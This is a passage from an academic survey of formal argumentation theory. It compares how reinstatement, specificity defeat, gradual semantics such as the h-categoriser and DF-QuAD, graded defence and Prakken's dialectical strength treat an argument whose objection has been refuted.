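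Their solution adapts a requirement that the philosopher Carl Hempel placed on statistical explanations. What one infers about a class, given the total evidence, must hold with the same probability for any subclass. Defeasible arguments usually carry no probabilities, so Bodanza and Alessio ask for less: an argument about a class must not contradict what one would defeasibly conclude about a subclass, given everything one knows. They make this precise in several steps:

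- One argument is strictly more specific than another if any facts that activate it also activate the other, but not the reverse.
- A proper defeater of A is a strictly more specific argument that contradicts A's conclusion or one of its intermediate conclusions.
- Undermining evidence against A is any set of known facts that activates a proper defeater of A.
- An argument is maximally specific if there is no undermining evidence against it.
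- An undermining defeater of A is an argument such that any known facts that activate it also activate a proper defeater of A.

In Beth's case, the only particular fact is that she is a new employee in department X. It follows strictly that she is a new employee and that she works for Microsoft. B is strictly more specific than A, because being a new employee activates both arguments, while working for Microsoft activates only A. B also contradicts A, since a millionaire has at least half a million. So B is a proper defeater of A, and by the same reasoning C is a proper defeater of B.

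The conclusions of C and A are compatible, because a millionaire has at least half a million. But C is an undermining defeater of A, because the fact that activates C, Beth's place in department X, also activates B, which is a proper defeater of A. Adding this third attack to the framework gives attacks = {(B, A), (C, B), (C, A)}. Then F(∅) = {C} and F({C}) = {C}, so a reasoner accepts that Beth has at least half a million and draws no conclusion about whether she has a million. Defeating B no longer reinstates A, because C also attacks A.

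Bodanza and Alessio prove that in any chain of proper defeats, each argument is an undermining defeater of every argument further along. These extra defeats follow from the rules and the known facts, so nobody has to add them by hand.

The test is less strict than an earlier proposal by David Poole, which kept only the most specific arguments. Suppose Pedro is a lapwing. Lapwings are birds, birds tend to fly, and lapwings tend to nest on the ground. The argument about nesting is more specific, so Poole's proposal would discard the argument that Pedro flies, although the two do not conflict. Bodanza and Alessio keep both. They also let A recover in the blizzard example. Someone who accepts that the sighting was unreliable no longer treats "Tweety is a penguin" as a known fact, so nothing undermines the argument from Tweety being a bird.

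They disagree with Prakken about the thief. They argue that the riot sets a minimum of four years but no maximum, because theft combined with a more serious crime, such as murder, could bring more than six. The comparison is weak because murder is a separate offence with its own penalty, while the riot is only a circumstance of the theft. Their restatement of the case also causes a problem. It turns A into the claim that John, the thief, will serve up to six years and B into the claim that he will serve no more than three. These claims do not conflict, because anyone who serves no more than three years also serves no more than six. By their own definition, then, B is not a proper defeater of A, and A stands. Prakken's rules do conflict, because they concern which sentences are acceptable, and a five-year sentence is acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

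Bodanza and Alessio raise a harder problem themselves, using an example of Horty's. Most ruffed finches nest on Green Island. A subspecies, the least ruffed finch, nests about equally on Green Island and Sand Island. Frank is a least ruffed finch, so one should not conclude that he nests on Green Island. But "Frank nests on one of the two islands" does not contradict "Frank nests on Green Island", so the general argument has no proper defeater and passes the test. Horty solves the problem by adding a rule that least ruffed finches are an exception. Bodanza and Alessio would prefer a new kind of defeat that depends less on representation. Their later paper, *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement* (2017), adds a second kind of specificity defeater, the "cautious" defeater, alongside the proper kind.

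### Whether the reply saves the principle

Reinstatement applies only when accepted arguments have defeated every attacker. If being new is itself a reason not to apply the company-wide figure to Beth, A has an attacker that the three-argument chain left out. In that case, Horty's examples show that refuting B's conclusion may leave in place a fact that counts against A by itself, not that a defeated attacker still counts.

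One can test this by asking what remains true after C has defeated B:

| Case | What C refutes | What remains true | Does A recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard | the sighting of a penguin | nothing that counts against A | yes |
| Magic penguin | "Tweety does not fly" | Tweety is a penguin | no |
| Microsoft | "Beth has less than half a million" | Beth is a new employee | no |
| Witnesses | Bob's denial | Bob contradicted John | yes, for Prakken |
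| Theft | the three-year limit | the thief was poor | disputed |

This explains why direct reinstatement causes more trouble than indirect reinstatement. When C attacks only B's final conclusion, B's premises survive, and one of them may be a good reason to distrust A. In the blizzard case, B's premise is defeated too, so it no longer gives a reason to distrust A.

The table also shows a limit of the reply. Everyone agrees that the thief was poor, but they dispute whether his poverty blocks the ordinary rule for theft or merely competes with it. If it blocks the rule, one adds an undercutter and A stays out; otherwise, one omits the undercutter and A recovers. Reinstatement is valid in both cases, so it can't be used to decide between them.

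Prakken sees this danger and warns against tinkering with a representation to get a desired result. He asks for general principles that fix the representation in advance. He has one for statistics, the requirement of total evidence, which applies to Beth whatever anyone thinks of reinstatement. Testimony is less settled. Later in the same article he suggests that when two witnesses contradict each other, each undercuts the other's credibility. Bob's contradiction does count against John under that principle, and John's testimony recovers only because Prakken adds a further rule that lets Al's statement and some unspecified "special reasons" cancel the effect.

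He ends with a more relaxed view: principles of defeasible reasoning are heuristics for deciding what to accept, and a single counterexample does not refute a heuristic. This protects reinstatement, but if reinstatement is only a heuristic, its defenders cannot use it to settle a disputed case such as the thief's.

Still, a rule that considered only the pattern of attacks would do no better by giving up reinstatement. Horty's later slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, give one pattern two interpretations. In the first, a mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, a more reliable one claims to have disproved it, and a third, the most reliable of all, says that the second is too unreliable to trust. In the other, a captain orders an action, a major forbids it, and a colonel says to ignore the major. The captain's order should stand, but the first mathematician's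 claim should not, because someone less reliable than an untrustworthy source is untrustworthy too.

Both are cases of indirect reinstatement, the kind Horty had accepted in 2001. The third mathematician attacks the second one's reliability, just as the blizzard argument attacks the sighting. So limiting the objection to direct reinstatement does not separate the cases where the first argument should recover from those where it should not. By default, Horty's theory lets it recover in both stories. He stops the first mathematician's argument from recovering by adding a premise that excluding any source also excludes every weaker one. This changes the description of the case and keeps the rules of inference the same, as Prakken had recommended for Beth.

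## The case that refuted objections still weaken an argument

Supporters of residual weakening usually agree that a reasoner should accept A again once C has defeated B, but deny that A regains its full strength. They argue mainly that an attack lowers its target's strength but never reduces it to zero, so B keeps some strength after C's attack, and that strength counts against A.

### Attacks that weaken without killing

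The idea goes back to Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter's 2001 work on deductive arguments. They placed each argument at the root of a tree, with its attackers on the first level, their attackers on the second, and so on. A function called a categoriser turned the tree into a single number, the strength of the argument at the root. Another function, the accumulator, combined the strengths of all the arguments for or against a conclusion.

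In a paper first published in 2005, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex applied the categoriser to Dung's frameworks and compared two ways of valuing arguments. A local valuation uses only the strengths of an argument's direct attackers. A global valuation uses every chain of attacks that runs from an unattacked argument to the one being valued, and separates the chains that attack it from those that defend it.

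These valuations can give opposite results when an objection is refuted. Suppose A faces one unanswered objection, and someone then raises a second, which a third person refutes. A's local valuation gets worse because it now has two attackers, but its global valuation gets better because it has gained a defence. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex describe the refuted objection as "carrying a defence" for its target. But their global valuation still ranks unattacked arguments first, so both valuations rank C above A in the three-argument chain.

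In 2013, Amgoud and Ben-Naim gave the fullest reasons for void precedence. Dung's theory, as they read it, assumes that a successful attack "kills" its target and that one successful attack does as much damage as any number. They reject both assumptions. In one example, a doctor argues for surgery because the patient has cancer. A colleague replies that surgery is statistically unlikely to help. The reply weakens the case for surgery, but the first doctor may still operate, since a small chance is better than none. In another example, a buyer hears that a car must be powerful because of who made it, and then hears that the maker's engines fail early, its airbags are unreliable and its spare parts are expensive. Each objection lowers the buyer's confidence further.

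Neither example contains a refuted objection. Amgoud and Ben-Naim arrive at void precedence by applying the same idea twice. C only weakens B, so B keeps some strength and can still weaken A.

To test this, suppose a third doctor says that the statistics come from much older patients. If older patients are some guide to this one, the statistics keep some weight, and the case for surgery is a little weaker than it was without them. But if the third doctor shows that the statistics are about a different operation, they no longer seem to weaken the first doctor's case. Void precedence gives the same verdict in both situations, because a framework records only that C attacks B.

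Amgoud and Ben-Naim also derive void precedence from a more general postulate, strict counter-transitivity. Roughly, an argument ranks below another if its attackers are more numerous or more acceptable. An argument with one attacker has more attackers than an argument with none, so it must rank lower. The derivation is valid, but the postulate counts defeated attackers as well as undefeated ones. A defender of full restoration would count only undefeated attackers, and A has none.

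Their claim is also narrower than the postulate suggests. They accept that killing makes sense when arguments are formulas and attacks are contradictions, since one contradiction is enough to reject a formula, but they object to it for applications such as decision-making.

Void precedence has nevertheless become close to standard. Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical and Axiomatic Comparison of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, checked twelve methods of ranking arguments and found that eleven satisfy it. Skiba and colleagues still listed it among the principles for such methods in 2025. This popularity is weak evidence that the principle is true, because many designers built their methods to satisfy it. The principle's critics include Prakken, and Bonzon and colleagues themselves doubt that it suits persuasion.

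### The h-categoriser

Besnard and Hunter's categoriser, now usually called the h-categoriser, is the simplest rule with residual weakening:

strength(X) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of X's attackers)

For the chain:

- C has no attackers, so its strength is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.
- B has one attacker of strength 1, so its strength is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2.
- A has one attacker of strength 1/2, so its strength is 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

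Besnard and Hunter did not allow cycles, but Pu and colleagues later proved that the equations have exactly one solution on any finite framework.

Delobelle and Villata, in *Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, measure how much one argument affects another by deleting the first and recalculating the second's strength. To measure an attacker's effect, they first remove whatever attacks it. On the chain, B's impact on A is −1/2, because A has strength 1 without B and 1/2 when B is unopposed. C's impact on A is +1/6, because it raises A from 1/2 to 2/3, so refuting B restores only a third of the strength A lost.

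Each additional independent proof that the penguin sighting was worthless strengthens A, but no number of them returns A to 1. If k unattacked arguments refute B, then B has strength 1/(k + 1) and A has strength (k + 1)/(k + 2). Two refutations raise A to 3/4, and nine raise it to 10/11.

Under the rule, defeating an objection also leaves an argument only slightly stronger than disputing it does. Suppose B and C attack each other and nothing settles the matter. All three arguments then have a strength of about 0.618, the solution of x = 1/(1 + x). A has a strength of 0.5 if B is unanswered, 0.618 if B is in dispute, 0.667 if C defeats B, and 1 if nobody ever raised B. Disputing B therefore gives A most of the small recovery that defeating B would.

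Long chains have a similar problem. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex calculate that the strengths along a chain run 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625 and so on, approaching 0.618 from both sides. Dung's theory rejects the argument at 0.6 and accepts the one at 0.625.

Frameworks built from logical formulas raise another difficulty. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so anyone who assumes both p and not-p can construct an attack on any other assumption. In *Ranking-based Argumentation Semantics Applied to Logical Argumentation*, Heyninck, Raddaoui and Straßer (2023) work through a case with the assumptions p, not-p and q. The h-categoriser gives q a strength of only 0.71, although q has nothing to do with the contradiction. They point out that almost every argument in such a framework is attacked, so void precedence rarely applies. They replace it with a weaker principle on which assumptions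 that take no part in any contradiction rank at least as high as all others. The example satisfies this principle, since q ranks above p and not-p. But it is hard to defend the h-categoriser as a measure of how good q is when q loses more than a quarter of its strength to an objection that contradicts itself.

### Adding up refuted objections

The h-categoriser adds up the strengths of an argument's attackers, so each additional refuted objection weakens the argument further. If A has n attackers and a separate unattacked argument refutes each of them, every attacker has strength 1/2, and A has strength 1/(1 + n/2), or 2/(n + 2).

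Two other rules count only the strongest attacker. The first replaces the sum in the h-categoriser with the maximum. The second is fuzzy labelling, which da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata designed for agents who only partly trust their sources. When every source is fully trustworthy, each argument's value settles at 1 minus the strength of its strongest attacker.

| Objections to A | h-categoriser | h-categoriser with maximum | Fuzzy labelling |
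|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one refuted | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| two refuted | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| ten refuted | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| one unanswered | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under the h-categoriser, two refuted objections weaken A as much as one unanswered objection, and ten refuted objections weaken it as much as five unanswered ones. With three refuted objections, A has strength 2/5 while each objection has 1/2, and further refuted objections make A weaker still. An agent that used these strengths to decide what to believe would then trust the penguin sighting more than the argument it failed to defeat.

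Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex mention the possibility of accepting every argument with a strength above 0.5, though Amgoud and Ben-Naim do not suggest using a ranking this way. Under that rule, a reasoner would accept A after one refuted objection and stop accepting it after two. Refuted objections could then undo A's restored acceptance as well as weaken it.

The best case for accumulation is Amgoud and Ben-Naim's example of choosing a car. A red car and a blue car both have five stars from a magazine that ignores some costs. The red car costs 1,000 euros more, and nothing offsets this. The blue car has a 50 per cent chance of engine failure and a 50 per cent chance of theft, each of which would cost 2,000 euros. A friend can take 10 per cent off the repair bill, and thefts are 10 per cent rarer in the neighbourhood than on average. These reductions bring the blue car's expected costs to about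 900 euros for the engine and 900 for theft, so two answered objections together outweigh one unanswered objection of 1,000 euros. If the red car cost 4,000 euros more, the result would be reversed. Amgoud and Ben-Naim conclude that the graph alone cannot determine which car should rank higher.

This example shows convincingly that objections can add up, but the replies in it don't refute any of them. A 10 per cent discount still leaves 90 per cent of the repair bill. If the friend had offered to repair the engine for free, the first objection would have added nothing to the total. The example supports adding up whatever force remains after each reply, but it cannot show that some force always remains.

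Even someone who accepts accumulation has to choose a rate of exchange between refuted and unanswered objections. Bonzon and colleagues describe a family of rules that makes the choice explicit. Each argument has a burden, where a higher burden means a weaker argument, and a parameter α sets how much the quality of the attackers matters compared with their number:

burden(X) = 1 + (the sum, over X's attackers Y, of 1/burden(Y)^α)^(1/α)

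An unattacked argument has a burden of 1, while a refuted objection and an argument with one unanswered objection each have a burden of 2. An argument A with n refuted objections has a burden of 1 + n^(1/α)/2, which equals 2 when n = 2^α. If α is 1, two refuted objections weaken A as much as one unanswered objection, as with the h-categoriser. If α is 5, it takes 32 refuted objections to do the same. Void precedence holds for every α, so it doesn't help us choose between these values of α.

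Some methods keep void precedence but prevent refuted objections from ever doing more damage than an unanswered one. Bonzon and colleagues call this property "Attack vs Full Defense". It requires that, in a framework without cycles, a fully defended argument ranks above an argument whose only attacker is unanswered. The h-categoriser lacks this property, but a method by Matt and Toni has it. They define an argument's strength as the value of a game in which a proponent picks a set of arguments that includes it and an opponent picks a set to attack the proponent's. In Bonzon and colleagues' main example, this method gives 1 to unattacked arguments, 0.5 to arguments with one or two refuted objections, and 0.25 to arguments with one unanswered objection. Another solution is to use Dung's rules to decide which arguments are accepted, then rank only those.

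So accumulation is a serious objection to the h-categoriser but not to residual weakening in general, because a person can consistently hold that one refuted objection weakens an argument and that a hundred weaken it no further.

### Graded defence

Grossi and Modgil's *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments* introduces degrees of acceptability without giving each argument a number. It starts from the principles that, other things being equal, an argument is better off with fewer attackers and with more defenders.

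They build both principles into Dung's definition of defence by adding two whole numbers, m and n. An attacker is "insufficiently answered" if fewer than n members of a set S attack it. S defends an argument to the standard (m, n) if fewer than m of the argument's attackers are insufficiently answered. Dung's own definition is the standard (1, 1). Lowering m or raising n makes the standard more demanding.

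Iterating from the empty set, as with Dung's function F, gives these results on the chain:

| Standard | What it requires | Arguments that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | at least two replies to every attacker | C |
| (1, 1) | at least one reply to every attacker | A and C |
| (2, 2) | no more than one attacker with fewer than two replies | A, B and C |

An argument ranks above another if it meets every standard that the other meets and at least one more. C therefore ranks above A, and A above B. The standard (2, 2) allows one attacker, so a reasoner may accept A and B together at that standard even though B attacks A.

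This approach handles accumulation better than the h-categoriser. With two refuted objections, A still meets (1, 1), but it no longer meets (2, 2), because each objection has only one reply. An argument with one unanswered objection meets (2, 2) but not (1, 1). Each meets a standard that the other fails, so the method does not rank them. A can never rank below an argument with an unanswered objection, because A meets Dung's standard however many refuted objections it has, and the other argument never does.

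Grossi and Modgil also disagree with the global valuation of Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex. They hold that if an argument already has an unanswered objection, a further objection makes the argument worse, even if someone refutes the new objection.

Grossi and Modgil (2018), in *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation*, illustrate the theory with a politician who says that removing a dictator would bring democracy. An objector argues that the politician is not an honest source, because the head of an official inquiry said he had lied. A defender replies that the inquiry's report never used the word "lie". Grossi and Modgil think the politician's testimony is now weaker than if nobody had questioned his honesty. They say that if someone then questions his reliability on separate grounds, and that objection is also answered, both objections "continue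 to exert a weakening effect". They also cite experiments on human reasoners to support ranking unattacked arguments first.

Their verdict on the politician seems right, but the reply is poor, because a report can cast doubt on someone's honesty without using the word "lie". If the defender had shown that the inquiry concerned a different person, few people would think worse of the politician for it. As with the blue car, the example is persuasive because the reply leaves part of the objection in place.

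Void precedence fails in two parts of the graded theory, one of which is frameworks with infinitely many arguments. An argument with one attacker and k unattacked replies to that attacker fails the standard (1, k + 1), which every unattacked argument meets, so it ranks below unattacked arguments for any finite k. With infinitely many unattacked replies, it meets every standard and ranks equally with them. Similarly, the h-categoriser gives the argument a score of (k + 1)/(k + 2), which approaches an unattacked argument's score of 1 as k grows. On both theories, the argument recovers fully only in the limit of infinitely many replies, which no actual debate could reach.

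The other failure occurs with graded stable extensions. Suppose b attacks c, and an unconnected argument attacks itself. The self-attacking argument prevents stable extensions from existing at the standards that would have separated b from c, so b and c get the same rank. This tie doesn't support full restoration, because c has no defender. Stable semantics has long had this problem, since one bad argument can spoil the evaluation of unrelated ones.

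### Degrees with full recovery

Fuzzy labelling has already shown that a rule can use degrees and still restore A completely. DF-QuAD is a more flexible example. It gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which represents how good the argument is before anyone considers its attackers. DF-QuAD also allows for supporting arguments, but in a framework that has only attacks the rule is:

strength(X) = base score of X × (1 − strength of Y₁) × (1 − strength of Y₂) × …

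where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are X's attackers. The result for the chain depends on the base scores:

| Base score of every argument | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 |

Under this formula, whether A recovers fully depends on the base scores. With base scores of 1, C reduces B's strength to 0 and A recovers fully, but with base scores of 0.5, A ends up at 0.375, three quarters of the 0.5 it would have had without B.

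If A, B and C have base scores a, b and c, A's strength is a × (1 − b(1 − c)). A therefore permanently loses the fraction b(1 − c) of its base score, which doesn't depend on a. On this rule, whether A recovers fully depends on how good the refutation is. If c is 1, A loses nothing, whatever the value of b. For example, if A and B have base scores of 0.5 and C has a base score of 1, A returns to exactly 0.5.

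In this case too, the effects of refuted objections add up when the refutations are imperfect. With all base scores at 0.5, two refuted objections reduce A to about 0.28. Three reduce it to about 0.21, which is lower than the 0.25 that would result from a single unanswered objection.

Recent work on base scores does not build residual weakening into its general principles. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) uses a principle called stability, under which an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. Stability is a special case of balance, under which an argument also keeps its base score if its attackers and supporters are equally strong. Suppose A has no supporters and its only attacker has a strength of zero. On a natural reading of balance, the two sides are equally strong, so A keeps its base score. But balance does not determine whether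 a refuted attacker's strength is ever zero.

*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends degrees of strength to frameworks in which sets of assumptions attack one another. It defines an assumption's strength as the limit of a process that repeatedly combines the current strengths of its attackers and supporters. Every semantics of this kind satisfies anonymity, independence and directionality, which together make an assumption's strength depend only on the structure of the parts of the framework from which attacks or support can reach it. These principles do not determine how strong a defended assumption should be compared with one that has no attackers.

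Pollock's 1987 theory gave arguments only two statuses, but in the early 2000s he developed an account of degrees of justification. As Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex summarise his 2001 version, a belief's degree depends on the strength of the arguments for it and of the arguments for whatever attacks it. Pollock argued that a defeater too weak to defeat an argument outright can still diminish it. To calculate the diminished strength, he subtracted the defeater's degree from the argument's strength, with a minimum of zero.

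Suppose A has a strength of 0.8 and B has 0.6. If nothing attacks B, it reduces A to 0.2. If C has a strength of 0.6 or more, B falls to zero and A returns to 0.8. If C has only 0.4, it weakens B to 0.2 without defeating it, and A reaches 0.6. So for Pollock, a defeater that is defeated outright no longer weakens its target, but one that has only lost some of its strength still does.

DF-QuAD gives a different answer with the same numbers. If C has a base score of 0.6, B keeps 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and A gets 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. For Pollock, a reply as strong as the objection removes it completely, whereas DF-QuAD requires a reply of strength 1. Two people can therefore agree that arguments have degrees of strength and that a worthless objection does no harm, but still disagree about most actual refutations.

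### Whether defeat leaves an attacker with any force

One can derive residual weakening on the chain from two assumptions. Suppose that an argument's strength depends only on its attackers, and that an unattacked argument has a strength of 1. Then suppose:

1. Even the strongest attack leaves its target with some strength.
2. An attacker with any strength at all lowers the strength of its target.

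C leaves B with some strength (assumption 1), and B then lowers A below 1 (assumption 2). The h-categoriser satisfies both assumptions. Fuzzy labelling violates assumption 1, as does DF-QuAD when every base score is 1.

One could instead deny assumption 2 and hold that an attack below some threshold has no effect. Modgil and Prakken's test for rebuttals in effect sets such a threshold, because a rebuttal fails completely when its target is stronger. But a threshold seems hard to justify for degrees of strength. If B still gives some reason to think that Tweety does not fly, a careful reasoner should be a little less confident that Tweety flies, even if that reason is too weak to change the verdict.

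That leaves assumption 1, which contradicts the premise that a defeated attacker does not stand. It is plausible for the blizzard reply, since the sighting may still carry some weight, but much less plausible for other replies. If C shows that the observer was looking at a different animal, then B gives no reason to doubt that Tweety flies.

Dung's frameworks use the same arrow whether C shows that B is worthless or only outweighs it or makes it less likely. Void precedence is therefore too strong as a rule for every framework, since it lowers A even in the first case. Full restoration raises A too far if "defeated" also covers the other cases, where B still has some force.

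## The case that surviving an objection strengthens an argument

Full restoration and residual weakening both assume that an objection never strengthens an argument. Some critics of void precedence reject this. An argument without attackers may simply be unexamined, whereas one whose supporters have answered several objections has withstood scrutiny.

### Answering an objection before anyone raises it

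In *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles*, Bonzon and colleagues illustrate procatalepsis, or answering an objection before the audience raises it, with a sales pitch:

- a₁: This is a high-performance family car with a diesel engine, and it costs 32,000.
- a₂: Diesel engines generally perform worse than petrol engines.
- a₃: With these new engines the difference is negligible.
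- a₄: The price seems high.
- a₅: The car will pay for itself, because diesel engines last longer than any other kind.

Here a₂ and a₄ attack a₁, while a₃ attacks a₂ and a₅ attacks a₄. Bonzon and colleagues think the whole pitch persuades better than a₁ alone, because the buyer comes to believe that objecting is pointless and has fewer new objections to find.

They define a persuasion pitch as a tree of arguments in which the main argument has at least one attacker and every line of attack ends in an unattacked reply. A ranking method satisfies their procatalepsis principle if, in at least one such pitch, the main argument ranks at least as high as an unattacked argument. They chose this weak version because they doubt that one answered objection is always enough.

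This principle is inconsistent with void precedence because the main argument of any pitch has an attacker. Void precedence therefore ranks every unattacked argument strictly above that argument, however many objections the speaker answers, so no pitch can meet the condition.

This result gives no special support to the view that surviving an objection strengthens an argument. The principle requires only a tie, and Dung's theory already puts a defended argument in the same class as an unattacked one. So void precedence conflicts with full restoration for the same reason it conflicts with procatalepsis.

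Bonzon and colleagues go further in their own ranking method. It initially gives each unattacked argument a weight of 1 and each attacked argument a weight of 0. These weights then spread along the attacks, and a damping factor δ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them at every step:

score(X) = X's own weight − δ × (total weight one attack away) + δ² × (total weight two attacks away) − …

On the three-argument chain, C scores 1, B scores −δ and A scores δ², so A always ranks below C. But if A has n objections and each has one unattacked reply, A scores nδ², which is more than C's score of 1 whenever δ is greater than 1/√n.

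| Objections to A | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one refuted | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| two refuted | 0.32 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| ten refuted | 1.6 | 4.9 | 6.4 |

With δ at 0.8, the first refuted objection lowers A's score and the second raises it above where it started. Under this method, a speaker could raise A's score without limit by inventing foolish objections and refuting them. The h-categoriser has the opposite fault, since every refuted objection makes A weaker.

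The method also fits poorly with the idea that arguments gain from passing tests. Suppose A faces one objection, which two people refute independently. A again scores 2δ², the same as if it had survived two different objections. The tie-breaking rule, which also gives some weight to attacked arguments, even ranks the case with one objection higher. So the method favors arguments with more replies, and takes little account of how many different objections they have survived.

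### Kinds of strength

Prakken thinks that much of this debate runs together different things that people call strength. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, he starts from Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic (testing ideas through critical discussion) and rhetoric (effective persuasion). He then divides logical strength into an inferential and a contextual part. A refuted objection should affect each kind differently:

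- Inferential strength is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion when one looks at the argument alone. A refuted objection should leave it unchanged. That Tweety is a bird supports the conclusion that Tweety flies equally well before the penguin sighting and after it.
- Contextual strength is how well the argument supports its conclusion given all the relevant arguments. Dung's semantics measure this kind. An objection lowers it, and a complete refutation should restore it. The refutation should not raise it any higher, because the blizzard gives no new reason to think that Tweety flies.
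- Dialectical strength is how well an argument can withstand challenge in a discussion. A refuted objection could lower, restore or raise it, because the reply deals with one challenge but may give an opponent something new to attack.
- Rhetorical strength is how well an argument persuades an audience. A buyer who was already worried about the price may find the pitch more convincing once the seller has dealt with it, while another buyer may start to worry only because the seller mentioned it. Which effect is more common is a question for psychology.

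Prakken classes procatalepsis as rhetorical. In its rubric for judging arguments by language models, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) instead lists the rebuttal of foreseeable counter-arguments under dialectic and rates persuasiveness separately. Each classification fits some cases. A seller who answers the most serious objections to the car makes a better case as well as a more persuasive one, but answering only the easy ones probably just makes the case more persuasive.

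### Critical questions as tests

Arguments often follow standard patterns, such as relying on a witness, and each pattern comes with critical questions. For a witness, these include whether she could see clearly and whether she has a reason to lie. Prakken suggests that one might regard an argument as dialectically stronger the more of these questions its supporters have successfully answered.

A calculation shows why this could be right. Suppose that 80 out of 100 witnesses are reliable, and that asking about the view exposes half of the unreliable ones and none of the reliable ones. Then 80 reliable and 10 unreliable witnesses pass. A witness who passes has an 80 in 90 chance of being reliable, or about 89 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a witness nobody has questioned.

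The improvement depends on how well the question exposes bad witnesses. If a friendly lawyer asks only questions that any witness could answer, all 100 pass and the figure stays at 80 per cent. The car seller is in a similar position because he chooses which objections to raise. An objection from a hostile expert is a better test, but the expert may have had a reason to doubt this particular witness. In that case, some of the credibility the witness gains by answering only makes up for the doubt the objection created.

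Prakken offers the suggestion as one of several possible criteria. Another is that an argument is dialectically weaker the more attacks on it the discussion still allows. The two can conflict, because answering a question usually means making a further claim, which someone can attack. His formal model develops only the second criterion, so it does not account for a question's power to expose faults.

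### Counting the ways to attack an argument

Prakken, in *Formalising an Aspect of Argument Strength*, measures how exposed an argument is to future attack. The model needs more than the framework that people have built so far:

1. A larger background framework contains all the arguments and attacks that could still come up.
2. An expansion adds some of these to the current framework. The rules of the discussion may forbid some expansions, as when a judge excludes evidence.
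3. Each argument has attack targets, which are the places where someone could attack it, such as a premise or an inference.
4. An attack point of A is a smallest set of targets, on A or its defenders, such that an allowed expansion attacking all of them would lower A's status.

An argument that is currently accepted is stronger than one that is undecided, and an undecided argument is stronger than a rejected one. If two arguments have the same status, the one with fewer attack points is stronger.

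A is accepted both when it stands alone and when B attacks it and C attacks B, so the comparison between the two cases depends on A's attack points. Suppose that A and C have one target each and that the rules allow every expansion. The result depends on which further attacks are possible. The table gives A's attack points first when it stands alone and then when C defends it.

| | Someone could attack C | Nobody could attack C |
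|---|---|---|
| Someone could attack A in another way | 1 and 2: A is stronger alone | 1 and 1: equal |
| B is the only possible attack on A | 1 and 1: equal | 1 and 0: A is stronger defended |

Prakken works out three of these cases, and the top right one follows from the same definitions. In the Tweety example, A is stronger alone than after the exchange if opponents could still object that Tweety has a broken wing and could also deny that there was a blizzard, because the reply about the blizzard has given them a second way to defeat A. But if the penguin sighting was the only possible objection and nobody can deny the blizzard, A is stronger after the exchange, because no objection remains.

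That last advantage depends on when the discussion ends. *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength* (Prakken, 2024) replaces the single attack with a game in which the opponent and the proponent take turns expanding the framework. An attack point now counts only if the opponent can win from it within a chosen number of moves. Suppose that B is the only possible attack on A, that nobody can attack C, and that players must include every attack between the arguments they have introduced. In a game of one move, the opponent wins by raising B, so A alone is weaker than A defended. In a longer game, the proponent answers with C and wins. A alone then has no attack points either, so the two cases are equal.

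So in this case, answering an objection in advance helps only if there might be no chance to answer it later. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026) takes a similar approach to whether an argument is plausible at all. It calls an argument tenable if its proponent has a winning strategy against every line of attack, in a dispute where both sides must defend whatever they have put forward. The proponent must have an answer to each objection, whether or not anyone has raised it yet.

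Prakken's 2024 article also gives an example in which dialectical and rhetorical strength differ. A teacher refuses a student a second attempt at an exam because the student missed too many lectures. The student might object that he was ill, so the teacher adds that unreported illness is no excuse. If opponents have a good attack available on every target, the refusal alone can be attacked at two points, its conclusion and its inference. The reply about reporting adds two more, its own conclusion and inference. The longer refusal may well persuade more people, but it is easier to appeal against. Prakken notes that many decision-makers justify their decisions as briefly as possible for this reason.

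### Which principles fail

The four cases in the table refute two published principles. Void precedence requires A to be stronger alone in all four, but it is only in the top left. "Strict Addition of Defense Branch" requires a refuted objection to make any argument stronger, which happens only in the bottom right. Strictly speaking, void precedence compares arguments within one framework, so Prakken's counterexample places a defended argument next to a separate unattacked one. Prakken's counterexample also refutes the principle that an argument with fewer attackers is always stronger.

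Other principles fail because they depend only on the pattern of attacks. One ranks all unattacked arguments equally, but in Prakken's model an argument with two attackable premises can be weaker than an argument with one. When Prakken combines the model with Dung's semantics, only one of the eighteen published principles he tests holds in general. This is "Attack vs Full Defense", which the h-categoriser violates. In the simpler 2022 version, any two arguments can also be compared.

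Prakken concedes that these failures might count against his model rather than the principles. He defends the model by saying that most of the principles rest on intuitions alone, and that it discourages opponents from raising as many nonsensical objections as possible, which would damage an argument if refuted objections always weakened it. This is a good reason not to let refuted attackers affect an argument's strength. It is an equally good reason to object to a method like that of Bonzon and colleagues, under which speakers benefit from raising nonsensical objections to their own arguments.

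### Whether the positions contradict each other

The best reply for supporters of void precedence is that they are measuring the strength of the argument itself, not its persuasiveness or its prospects in a debate. In a passage that Prakken quotes, Amgoud says that this strength depends on how plausible the premises are, how well they support the claim, and how acceptable the claim was beforehand. On this view, attacks reveal weaknesses in these three things, so "the less an argument is attacked, the stronger it is." Anticipating an objection does not in itself improve any of them.

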